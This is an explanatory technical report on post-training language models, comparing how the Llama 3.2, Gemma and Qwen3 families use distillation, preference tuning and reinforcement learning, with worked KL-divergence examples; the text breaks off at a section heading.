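# Distilling small language models from larger siblings in place of preference tuning and reinforcement learning

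## What do the preference and reinforcement stages do, and where can distillation enter?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, usually larger network, the teacher. The small student is useful because it costs less to run and fits on a laptop or a phone. Among language models, the two often come from the same developer, because companies that publish their models' weights tend to release a family of siblings, from around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to several hundred billion.

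After learning to predict text, a chat assistant normally goes through a long sequence of further training stages, the later of which use human preferences and reinforcement learning. For their smallest models, some developers have skipped part of that sequence and trained the model to imitate a larger sibling that had already been through it. Whether this suggests that the later stages fail on small models depends on what each stage does, where in the sequence the imitation happens, and what "fail" means.

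### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns from a vast quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name and then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Post-training is the set of stages that produce the second kind of behaviour.

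In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, the researcher Siri took a base model from Meta's Llama 3.2 family through these stages, using an open recipe on one machine with eight GPUs, and tested it after each one. (The introduction names the 3B model, but the description of the experiment names the 1B.) Siri began with mid-training, which is more next-token prediction, here on about 35 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. That alone raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 34%, but hardly changed its ability to follow instructions.

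Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it applies only to the response, so the model learns to answer as the examples do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts. Lambert puts the useful number today at around a million. Language models now write most of the responses. In Siri's run, SFT roughly tripled the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a required number of sentences, and added about two points in mathematics.

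SFT gives a model something to copy, but it carries no information about which of two plausible answers is better. For that, developers collect comparisons. A person, or nowadays often another model, looks at two responses to a prompt and picks one, and the developer trains a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model assigns each response a single number r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

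P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts.

Rejection sampling takes less compute than other ways of using a reward model. The model generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer runs SFT again on the best. This increases the frequency of good behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

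In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm also penalises drift away from the SFT model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. RLHF changes tone, helpfulness and the handling of harmful requests, which people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers preferred a 1.3B model trained this way to the 175B GPT-3. This is early evidence that RLHF can help small models, but GPT-3 was a plain base model, so the comparison includes the effect of SFT as well as RLHF.

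Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons and dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the objective of RLHF has an exact solution, in which a response's reward is (up to a term that depends only on the prompt) proportional to how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Substituting that into the formula above leaves an ordinary loss on each pair:

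loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the frozen starting model, σ the S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability, and β a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. This can happen even if the chosen response becomes less probable, and Lambert notes that in practice both responses often do, the rejected one more so. Preference tuning is the common name for RLHF, DPO and related methods.

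Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on problems with checkable answers and replaces the reward model with a program that checks them. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the program gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for any other answer. For code, it runs tests. RLVR raises accuracy in mathematics and programming and is the main source of the long written-out reasoning in recent models. The model can learn from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, so many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The same collection will contain fewer such problems for a weaker model.

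Siri's percentage scores show how differently the stages act. A range means the write-up has more than one figure for that stage.

| Stage completed | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | 13 | 23 |
| Mid-training | 34 | 15 | 26 |
| SFT | 36–37 | 46–52 | 27 |
| Preference tuning (a DPO variant) | 37 | 55–61 | 21–26 |
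| RLVR, 400 steps on mathematics | 72 | 57 | 27 |

This report concerns the last two stages, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The full pipeline means that the model itself goes through SFT, followed by preference tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

### What a teacher adds

At every step, a language model produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Ordinary pretraining and SFT push these probabilities toward a one-hot target, which gives 1 to the token that came next in the text and 0 to every other token.

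When a model predicts the last word of "She poured the tea into a cup", the one-hot target assigns 1 to "cup". A teacher might instead assign 0.60 to "cup", 0.25 to "mug", 0.10 to "flask" and 0.05 to "bowl" (the numbers are invented). Suppose two students both assign 0.60 to "cup". The first matches the teacher on the remaining words, while the second assigns 0.30 to "bowl" and 0.05 each to "mug" and "flask". Under the one-hot target, both have a loss of 0.51 because only the probability of "cup" counts. Against the teacher's full distribution, their losses are 1.03 and 1.42, so training also corrects the second student's probabilities for the remaining words.

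Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and argued that a network's probabilities for wrong answers hold much of what it has learned about how to generalise. For example, an image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well cut its errors to 74. When they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single bias term, so it had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on other digits. These were small image classifiers, and an assistant's manners may not transfer the same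 way.

With language models, "distillation" also has a looser meaning. Lambert observes that people use it for any training of a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, including plain SFT on text the stronger model wrote, where the student has no access to the logits. That is the simplest form of off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token using its own probabilities. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the purpose as closing the gap between fixed demonstrations and the situations a model meets in use. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to a chess player learning only whether they won, which gives one piece of information per game, and on-policy distillation to having a coach mark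 every move, which gives dozens.

### Three places to distil

A developer can distil during pretraining by training the student on the teacher's probabilities, either alongside or in place of the one-hot targets in the text. This produces a better base model, which still has to be turned into an assistant and can go through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning like any other base model. Meta's small Llama 3.2 models are an example of this approach.

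Distillation can also come in post-training, before a reinforcement stage. Here the teacher is an assistant model, and the student learns its way of answering and reasoning, which gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. Much of the appeal is that RLVR needs problems the student already solves some of the time, and training on worked solutions increases the number of such problems. Google's Gemma 2 and 3 combine distillation and reinforcement learning in post-training.

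The developer can also distil in post-training and leave out the reinforcement stage. This is the only option in which distillation replaces that stage, and among the families that people usually mention together, only the lightweight models of Alibaba's Qwen3 use it. Alibaba still ran the preference and reinforcement stages on the larger siblings that serve as teachers, so the small models get the effects of those stages indirectly, through distillation.

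All of these are called "distilled models", so the label is nearly useless as evidence that distillation replaced a training stage. A 1B model that "was distilled from" a larger one may still have gone through the whole pipeline afterwards. To find out whether anything was replaced, one has to check which stages the developer ran on the small model's own weights after pretraining.

Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which a developer trains several specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning, for example one for code and one for mathematics, and then distils them into a single final model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten. Both are very large models, and the distillation merges skills that reinforcement learning has already produced, so its use does not imply that reinforcement learning fails at that size.

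### Three meanings of "works"

The claim that the pipeline does not work on small models is also ambiguous. It might mean that training is unstable or fails to improve what it targets. Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", but they were describing RLHF in general, and their remedy, DPO, is still preference tuning. When Siri applied RLVR to a 1B model, the reward rose from about 0.2 to over 0.6 in 400 steps, and accuracy on GSM8K nearly doubled. RLVR therefore worked in this sense, at least in mathematics and on one model.

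It might mean that the pipeline weakens other capabilities too much. Ouyang and colleagues called this the alignment tax. Their models got worse at reading comprehension and translation from French during RLHF, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining text into the updates. A small model has less capability to spare, so one might expect it to lose more. Siri's table seems to show this, since the model's GPQA score in reasoning mode fell from 27 to 21 after preference tuning. I would not conclude much from that drop, however, because the questions have four options and every score in that column is close to what guessing would produce. Siri had also dropped the long examples from the preference data for lack of memory.

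Reinforcement learning can improve a small model and still be a worse use of compute than on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines cites a comparison from Qwen's report that starts with an 8B student that had already had off-policy distillation and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from an existing teacher raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours.

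Those figures would give a developer good reason to distil even if it didn't believe that reinforcement learning is unstable at 8B or damages the model. Another developer might distil because RLHF made its small models worse. The two decisions look the same from outside, so we need to ask whether published evidence can show which failure, if any, led a developer to distil.

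## Which open model families replaced those stages in their small models?

The training recipes show that Qwen3 is the only family introduced so far whose small models were trained by distillation instead of preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Alibaba seems to have brought back reinforcement learning later the same year, when it built small vision models on top of Qwen3.

### Distilling the base model

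Meta released Llama 3.2 1B and 3B in September 2024 for phones and other small devices. According to its *Llama 3.2* announcement (2024), Meta made both by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, removing whole parts of the network and adjusting what remained. It then pretrained the small models further to recover the performance lost in pruning. During that training, they learned to match the logits that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B produced for each token.

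Meta does not say how it combined the two teachers' logits, or whether the teachers were base models or finished assistants. Assistants could have passed on some of their manner at this point, though base models are the more natural choice for predicting ordinary text. Using the teachers added fairly little compute. According to the copy of Meta's model card that NVIDIA hosts, training the two small models on up to 9 trillion tokens took 830,000 GPU hours, and generating the logits took another 86,000.

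Meta turned the base models into assistants through several rounds of training, each with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, similar to its recipe for the larger Llama 3.1 models. Elsewhere on the card Meta calls this RLHF, apparently in the loose sense of any training on human preferences. It also applied the same safety measures as for Llama 3, including training on borderline and adversarial prompts and work on the tone of refusals. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in any of these families, therefore went through the full pipeline.

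Meta even repeated the preference stage when it compressed the models further. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* documentation, engineers made one set of compressed models by starting with each model after SFT and running another full round of SFT that simulated the lower precision. They then froze the main network, trained a small set of extra weights, and finished with DPO on both the network and the extra weights. Meta would have had little reason to run DPO again on the compressed models if it had found DPO harmful at 1B.

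That is evidence about Meta's judgement, but it doesn't show how much DPO helped. The model card has scores for the base models and the finished assistants but none for the models between SFT and DPO. Meta also warns developers that systems built on smaller models will have a different balance between safety and helpfulness from those built on larger models, and it recommends a separate safety filter.

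Google had distilled small base models earlier in 2024. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind explains that small models were improving mainly through longer training, with diminishing returns: the latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens to advance the state of the art by less than one or two percent. The team wanted each token to teach the model more. It therefore trained its 2B and 9B models to match a teacher's probabilities in place of the one-hot target, by minimising

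loss = −Σ P_T(x | context) · log P_S(x | context)

where P_T is the teacher's probability for a token x, P_S is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the calculation that gave the two students in the tea example their losses of 1.03 and 1.42. The largest sibling, the 27B, had no teacher in pretraining and learned from 13 trillion tokens of text in the ordinary way. The 9B saw 8 trillion tokens and the 2B saw 2 trillion.

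To measure what the teacher contributed, the team trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without a teacher and 67.7 with a 7B teacher. The team also trained three smaller models and measured their perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

| Student | Perplexity from scratch | Perplexity with a 7B teacher |
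|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

The benefit of distillation did not shrink as the student grew, at least up to 1B. The Gemma 2 team chose a 7B teacher for its experimental 2B model to keep the size ratio close to the one planned for the release, "from 27B to 9B". This implies that Gemma 2 27B taught the 9B. The team does not name the teacher of the released 2B model.

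This is good evidence that a teacher improves a small base model when the amount of text is fixed. But the comparison does not control for computation, and the distilled run needed an already trained 7B model and had to run it over the text. More importantly, both versions of the 2B model were base models, so the seven-point gain does not show whether RLHF works at 2B.

A year later, in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the team extended pretraining distillation to every size (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). A full set of teacher probabilities would contain about 262,000 numbers for every token of training text, one for each token in Gemma 3's vocabulary. The team instead sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It set the targets for all other tokens to zero and rescaled those for the sampled tokens to add up to 1. If such a sample caught only "cup" (0.60)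 and "mug" (0.25) in the tea example, their targets would become 0.71 and 0.29, and the student would learn to give "flask" and "bowl" no probability at that position. With 256 samples, the tokens left out are mostly ones to which the teacher gives very low probabilities.

Google also used pretraining distillation for the 27B model, so it was no longer reserving the method for models too small to learn from text alone, if it ever had. It used the method wherever it had a suitable teacher. The team experimented with teachers of different sizes but does not identify the one it used. A Gemini model would be a convenient choice because Gemma 3 shares its tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) with Gemini 2.0, but the team does not say that it used one.

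### Distillation alongside reinforcement learning

The Gemma models also learned from a teacher after pretraining, which makes them easier to mistake for models that skipped the later stages. Gemma 2's post-training began with SFT on real and synthetic prompts. A larger model wrote most of the responses, so this step was largely off-policy distillation. Some of the prompts were real users' questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the team discarded the chatbots' answers.

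The Gemma 2 team added on-policy distillation but describes it in one sentence, without saying how much data it used or how much the step helped. The team says the teacher was a larger model and applies the recipe to the whole family. Since the 27B is the largest Gemma 2 model, its teacher must have come from outside the family. The small models' teacher may have too, in which case it was not strictly a sibling.

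Copying a teacher can also transfer unwanted content and behavior. The team filtered personal information, unsafe responses, duplicates and examples of "mistaken self-identification" out of the synthetic data. A student trained on another model's answers can learn to introduce itself under the wrong name. The team also included examples that encouraged hedging, refusals and attribution to the supplied text, and found that these improved factual accuracy scores without lowering others.

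The team then applied RLHF to the distilled models, using a reward model trained on human preference data in English and the same prompts as in SFT. The reward model was about ten times as large as the model in training, which would mean roughly 20B parameters for the 2B. Gemma 2 2B therefore learned from larger networks at every stage, through one teacher's probabilities in pretraining, a teacher's responses and probabilities in fine-tuning, and the reward model's scores in RLHF. A reward model of the student's own size might have given worse results.

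Finally, the team averaged the weights of models from several runs with different settings. Averaging models that share a starting point often preserves their common features and reduces the peculiarities of single runs. It also makes the effect of each training stage harder to isolate, because the finished 2B model combines several versions trained with distillation and reinforcement learning. The team reports choosing the final data and settings to increase helpfulness and limit harms related to safety and hallucination.

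For Gemma 3, post-training again combined what the team calls an "improved version of knowledge distillation" from a large instruction-tuned teacher with a phase of reinforcement learning. The team doesn't name the teacher or describe the improvement. It names the three methods behind the reinforcement phase without explaining them:

- BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, trains a model so that a single response resembles the best of several that it could have written, with a reward model as the judge.
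- WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which makes the resulting judge harder to exploit than any one of them.
- WARP averages the weights of several models after reinforcement learning, to keep more of the original model's abilities while still raising the reward.

BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) belongs with reinforcement learning, despite its name. The model being trained generates several responses, a reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to produce responses like it. The method doesn't use a larger model's probabilities.

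Gemma 3 went through both RLHF and RLVR. Its rewards came from reward models trained on human feedback, which scored qualities such as helpfulness, and from running the model's code and checking its mathematics answers against known ones. The team describes one procedure for the family and exempts no size, so the 1B model probably went through the same stages as the 27B, though it may have had different settings or less data.

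To make compressed versions of Gemma 3, Google fine-tuned each model for about 5,000 steps at lower precision. It used the uncompressed model's probabilities as targets, on data similar to that of pretraining and post-training. Meta had finished one set of its compressed Llama models with DPO, but Google describes no separate preference stage, so distillation appears to have replaced repeating the pipeline here. However, the teacher and student were the same model at two levels of precision, and the full-precision model had already been through reinforcement learning.

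Google published much less about Gemma 4 than about Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) covers models from 2.3B to 31B parameters and describes both their pretraining and their post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. The one significant difference it gives is in post-training, which adds a thinking mode in which the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Neither description names a teacher, a distillation stage or a reinforcement stage. If "similar" covers the main steps, Gemma 4 also combined distillation with reinforcement learning, but that is an inference.

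Google DeepMind's model card lists the kinds of text, images and audio used in pretraining, but it does not explain how the smallest models learned to reason in thinking mode, which is the detail that would have helped most. A developer can teach a small model to reason at length by running RLVR on it, training it on a larger model's reasoning, or both. Whatever the team did had a large effect, since the 2.3B model solves 37.5% of AIME 2026 problems while Gemma 3 27B solves 20.8%.

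According to the model card, when a user switches thinking off, the 12B and larger models still write an empty block where the reasoning would go, but the 2.3B and 4.5B models do not. This suggests that the two smallest models had somewhat different fine-tuning data, though it could just be a formatting decision. It doesn't show whether they skipped reinforcement learning.

The Gemma 2 report uses "from scratch" to mean training without a teacher. The Gemma 4 report says the team trained the 12B model "from scratch", but there the phrase probably means only that the team didn't start from existing weights, because it comes in a passage about a new architecture that feeds images and sound directly into the language model.

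### Distillation instead of reinforcement learning

Qwen3 is the family that fits the popular description. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team presents eight models. Six, ranging from 0.6B to 32B parameters, are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, and the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion.

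The two largest models, the 32B and the 235B-A22B, went through four stages after pretraining. The first was a small amount of SFT on long worked solutions. The team used an older 72B model to discard questions that were too easy or had no checkable answer, then had QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, write the solutions. It removed wrong answers, guesses and heavy repetition. The team kept this stage short so that the model would learn the pattern of reasoning but still have room to improve through reinforcement learning. Training on QwQ-32B's solutions is itself off-policy distillation in the loose sense, so even the largest models in the family were partly distilled.

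The team then ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, chosen to be as hard as possible while still being learnable. The training used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The flagship's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Another round of SFT then trained the model on both reasoning and direct answers, so that a user could turn reasoning on or off in the same model.

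The last stage, general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, corresponds most closely to RLHF. Simple rules checked some responses, and the older 72B model graded others against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scored helpfulness, engagement and style. The team's stated aims for this stage also include following formats, using tools and avoiding invented facts when answering from documents, but not refusing harmful requests. Google, however, lists reducing harmfulness as an aim of Gemma 3's reinforcement phase, and Meta describes safety training for Llama 3.2.

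The remaining six models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B) went through none of these four stages. Instead, the team used what it calls strong-to-weak distillation, which has two phases. In the off-policy phase, the team trained the students on responses that teacher models had generated both with and without reasoning. This gave the students basic reasoning skills and taught them to switch between the two modes.

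In the on-policy phase, each student generated its own responses in one mode or the other. The team then adjusted the student's logits toward those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The teacher's token probabilities were the only training signal in this phase, which used no reward model or answer-checking program.

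The team writes that the approach "eliminates the necessity" of running the four stages separately for every small model, and that its purpose is to reduce computing and development work. This explicit statement is stronger evidence of replacement than a description that merely omitted a reinforcement stage would be. The team based the decision on what it calls preliminary experiments, including the comparison with reinforcement learning at 8B that Thinking Machines cites.

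The savings depend on having a teacher that has completed the four stages, as both of these teachers had. A company that wanted to release only a 4B model would have to train a larger one first or use someone else's.

"Lightweight" also covers a broad range here. The 14B model has more than 20 times as many parameters as the 0.6B, and the 30B-A3B has nearly as many in total as the 32B teacher, although it uses far fewer for each token. The boundary between 14B and 32B more likely reflects a decision about which models were worth the expense of a full run than a size below which reinforcement learning stops working, because the team had already improved an 8B model with it.

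Unlike Llama 3.2, Qwen3 was apparently pretrained without a teacher's logits. The Qwen3 Technical Report mentions none, and it describes the same three stages of ordinary pretraining for every size, on about 36 trillion tokens in total. Older Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of those tokens as textbooks, code and question-answer pairs. Under the loosest definition that is also distillation, but it applied to the flagship as much as to the 0.6B model.

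The team's account of strong-to-weak distillation lacks several details that matter for repeating the work. The team does not say which of the two teachers went with which student, how many prompts it used, or what they were about. It also does not give the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which affects what the student learns. The choice of prompts matters most for alignment, because if few of them were harmful requests, the students had few chances to learn how their teachers respond to those.

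### Reinforcement learning returns in Qwen3-VL

This description does not fit every model with Qwen3 in its name. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the same team, describes a later family that takes images and video as well as text. The family is built on Qwen3 and has dense models of 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B parameters and two mixture-of-experts models. Post-training again includes strong-to-weak distillation for the lightweight models, with the same off-policy and on-policy phases, but here distillation comes between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

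That final stage has two parts, much like the reinforcement stages of the Qwen3 flagships. One rewards correct answers to checkable problems in mathematics, code, logic and visual puzzles. The other rewards following instructions and matching human preferences across a wider set of tasks. The team also used it to correct faults left by SFT, such as mixing languages, repeating text and misreading clocks. These faults are rare in ordinary use, so the team collected prompts known to trigger them and penalised the model when the faults appeared.

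The small models appear to have gone through this stage too, although the team does not list the sizes that did. The team presents the three stages as the pipeline for the family and makes no exception for small models in the last one. "For training each model", it sampled 16 responses to every problem and dropped problems that the model already solved more than 90% of the time. It also reports that its reinforcement learning algorithm, SAPO, gave consistent improvements across model sizes.

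These remarks are not proof. "Each model" could refer to the versions with and without reasoning, and the improvements across sizes could come from experiments on unreleased models. The choice of problems also raises doubt, because the team filtered them with an early version of the 235B flagship, discarding any that it failed in all 16 attempts. A 2B model would never solve many of the remaining problems, and so would learn nothing from them. The team mentions no separate filter for the smaller models. Even so, the 2B, 4B and 8B models probably had reinforcement learning.

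If the team did add reinforcement learning after distillation, the most obvious reason is that it had distilled on text alone. The team found that this improved reasoning about images too, but a teacher that only demonstrates on text can't directly show a student how to locate an object in a picture or read a clock. Reinforcement learning could train the small models in those skills directly. The team does not offer this explanation, and it may simply have come to prefer adding reinforcement learning after distillation.

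In either case, the only family covered here that replaced reinforcement learning in its small models was followed within a year by a close relative that probably kept it. A developer that had concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't work on small models would have been unlikely to describe its pipeline this way.

### The recipes side by side

In the table, "not described" means the developer does not mention that step when describing the recipe. Synthetic training text does not count as distillation in pretraining here.

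| Model | Distilled in pretraining | Distilled in post-training | Preference or reinforcement stage kept | Teacher named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Yes, after pruning | Not described | Yes: DPO, after SFT and rejection sampling | Yes: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Yes | Yes, off-policy and on-policy | Yes: RLHF | Only by implication: the 27B for the 9B's pretraining |
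| Gemma 2 27B | No | Yes, off-policy and on-policy | Yes: RLHF | No |
| Gemma 3 1B to 27B | Yes, with 256 sampled logits per token | Yes | Yes: rewards from human feedback, code execution and known answers | No |
| Gemma 4, all sizes | Probably; "similar" to Gemma 3 | Probably; "similar" to Gemma 3 | Probably; "similar" to Gemma 3 | No |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B and 30B-A3B | Not described | Yes, off-policy and then on-policy | No | Yes: Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B |
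| Qwen3 32B and 235B-A22B | Not described | Only SFT on solutions by QwQ-32B | Yes: reasoning and general reinforcement learning | Yes: QwQ-32B |
| Qwen3-VL lightweight models | Not described | Yes, off-policy and then on-policy | Probably; no list of sizes | No |

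## How does a small model learn from a larger model's token probabilities?

The two phases of Qwen3's strong-to-weak distillation differ in which model generates the student's training text. Developers also have to choose how to measure the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Both choices affect what a student learns when it is too small to copy its teacher completely. One combination of these choices gives nearly the same training objective as RLHF.

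### Imitation on fixed text

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual objectives. The simplest is SFT on responses that the teacher wrote. At each position the loss is −log P_S(x), where x is the teacher's token and P_S(x) is the probability the student gives it. This loss doesn't use the teacher's probabilities for other tokens, so the student isn't shown which alternatives the teacher was also likely to choose.

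Over many responses, the teacher writes each token about as often as its probabilities imply. The average SFT loss is therefore the cross-entropy −Σ P_T(x) · log P_S(x), which Google minimised when it pretrained Gemma 2's small models. As Thinking Machines notes, training on sampled text and training on the full probabilities have the same objective, but the full probabilities are less noisy. If a teacher gives two words almost equal probability, the student needs many examples to learn this through SFT, whereas a single set of probabilities includes both values.

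Forward KL is this cross-entropy minus the teacher's own uncertainty:

KL(P_T ‖ P_S) = Σ P_T(x) · log( P_T(x) / P_S(x) )

The teacher's uncertainty does not depend on the student, so subtracting it changes the value of the loss but not the training. In the tea example, the teacher's uncertainty was 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the forward KL is 0 for the student that matched the teacher and 0.38 nats for the other.

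In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) used only this objective, without one-hot targets. They pruned Llama 3.1 8B to about 4B parameters and Mistral NeMo 12B to about 8B, then trained each small model to match the unpruned one on a fixed body of text. They did not have Meta's or Mistral's original training data, and they found that the teachers gave poorer guidance on unfamiliar text. They got better students by first training each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new data. As with Llama 3.2, the distilled base models then went through SFT and preference tuning.

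### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(P_S ‖ P_T) = Σ P_S(x) · log( P_S(x) / P_T(x) )

Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they rank imperfect students differently. Suppose a teacher completes "He sat down on the" with "sofa", "couch" or "ceiling", and neither of two students can reproduce its probabilities (the numbers are invented).

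| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| "couch" | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| "ceiling" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Forward KL from the teacher, in nats | | 0.566 | 0.317 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher, in nats | | 0.386 | 0.670 |

Student B is closer to the teacher by forward KL, and student A is closer by reverse KL. Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so A's low probability for "couch" adds 0.48 × log(0.48/0.08) = 0.860 to its divergence. B's large probability for "ceiling" has little effect because the teacher gives that word a probability of only 0.02. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so B's large probability for "ceiling" adds 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02) = 0.925, while A's low probability for "couch" does not increase its divergence.

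Student A would write a sensible sentence 98% of the time but with little variety, while student B would write that someone is on the ceiling in a third of its sentences. A small model that cannot represent all of its teacher's good answers faces this trade-off between variety and sense at every token. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate it by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Under forward KL, the curve spreads across the peaks and puts probability on the gaps between them, where the distribution has very little, whereas under reverse KL it concentrates on one major peak. They argue that a small language model trained with forward KL likewise gives too much probability to text that its teacher would almost never write.

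With enough capacity and perfect optimisation, the choice between forward and reverse KL divergence would not matter. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these conditions rarely hold for language models, and that recent methods increasingly use reverse KL because it has performed better.

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a 3B teacher into students of 77M to 800M parameters and found that the best measure depends on the task. Reverse KL clearly beat forward KL in training a student to follow general instructions. They think this may be because reverse KL concentrates on the main intent of an instruction. Forward KL did well on school mathematics, and a compromise between the two did best in translation. In summarisation, moving toward reverse KL generally made the summaries better but less varied when the student sampled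 from its full probabilities. The differences in quality shrank when it sampled more conservatively.

Reverse KL also has trouble teaching a student something new. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, derive how hard each measure pushes on a token's logit. Under forward KL, the push is the teacher's probability for the token minus the student's. Under reverse KL, the push is proportional to the student's probability, so it is close to zero for a token to which the student gives very little probability. If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives one of them 0.001, the upward push on that token is 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL.

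Strauss and colleagues tested this by teaching a 1.5B model to use 96 software library functions released after the model. With forward KL, the student quickly learned to name the right function as often as the teacher did, while reverse KL was much slower. But on competition mathematics, which the students could already do to some extent, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL for students of 0.6B and 1.7B, and its advantage grew as the teacher went from 4B to 32B. The larger teachers seem to have pushed the forward-KL students toward reasoning they could not carry out reliably.

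These results help explain why it makes sense to train off-policy first and then on-policy. According to Thinking Machines, SFT raises the student's probability on tokens to which it had given little or none, and training with reverse KL can then select among the options it now has.

### Why the student writes its own text

A student trained on teacher-written text learns to predict the next token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher wouldn't, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without doing so. After the first such mistake, it has to continue from a situation its training never covered, so another mistake becomes more likely. Robotics researchers had the same problem when they trained machines to imitate expert drivers, who rarely demonstrate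 how to recover from a skid.

On-policy distillation corrects this by guiding the student on text it has written itself, so the training text changes as the student improves. Agarwal and colleagues varied the share of student-written text in each task. On school mathematics, training only on the students' own solutions beat any mixture with a fixed set of worked solutions. In summarisation, an on-policy student trained on 5% of the articles and no human summaries outperformed students trained on teacher probabilities for the entire dataset.

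The choice of whose text to train on is separate from the choice of which KL divergence to minimise. Agarwal and colleagues often ran on-policy distillation with forward KL. Reverse KL fits on-policy distillation more naturally because it is an average weighted by the student's probabilities, so the student's own samples can be used to estimate it.

The student must write well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with students that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is also the starting point for RLHF.

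### One training step

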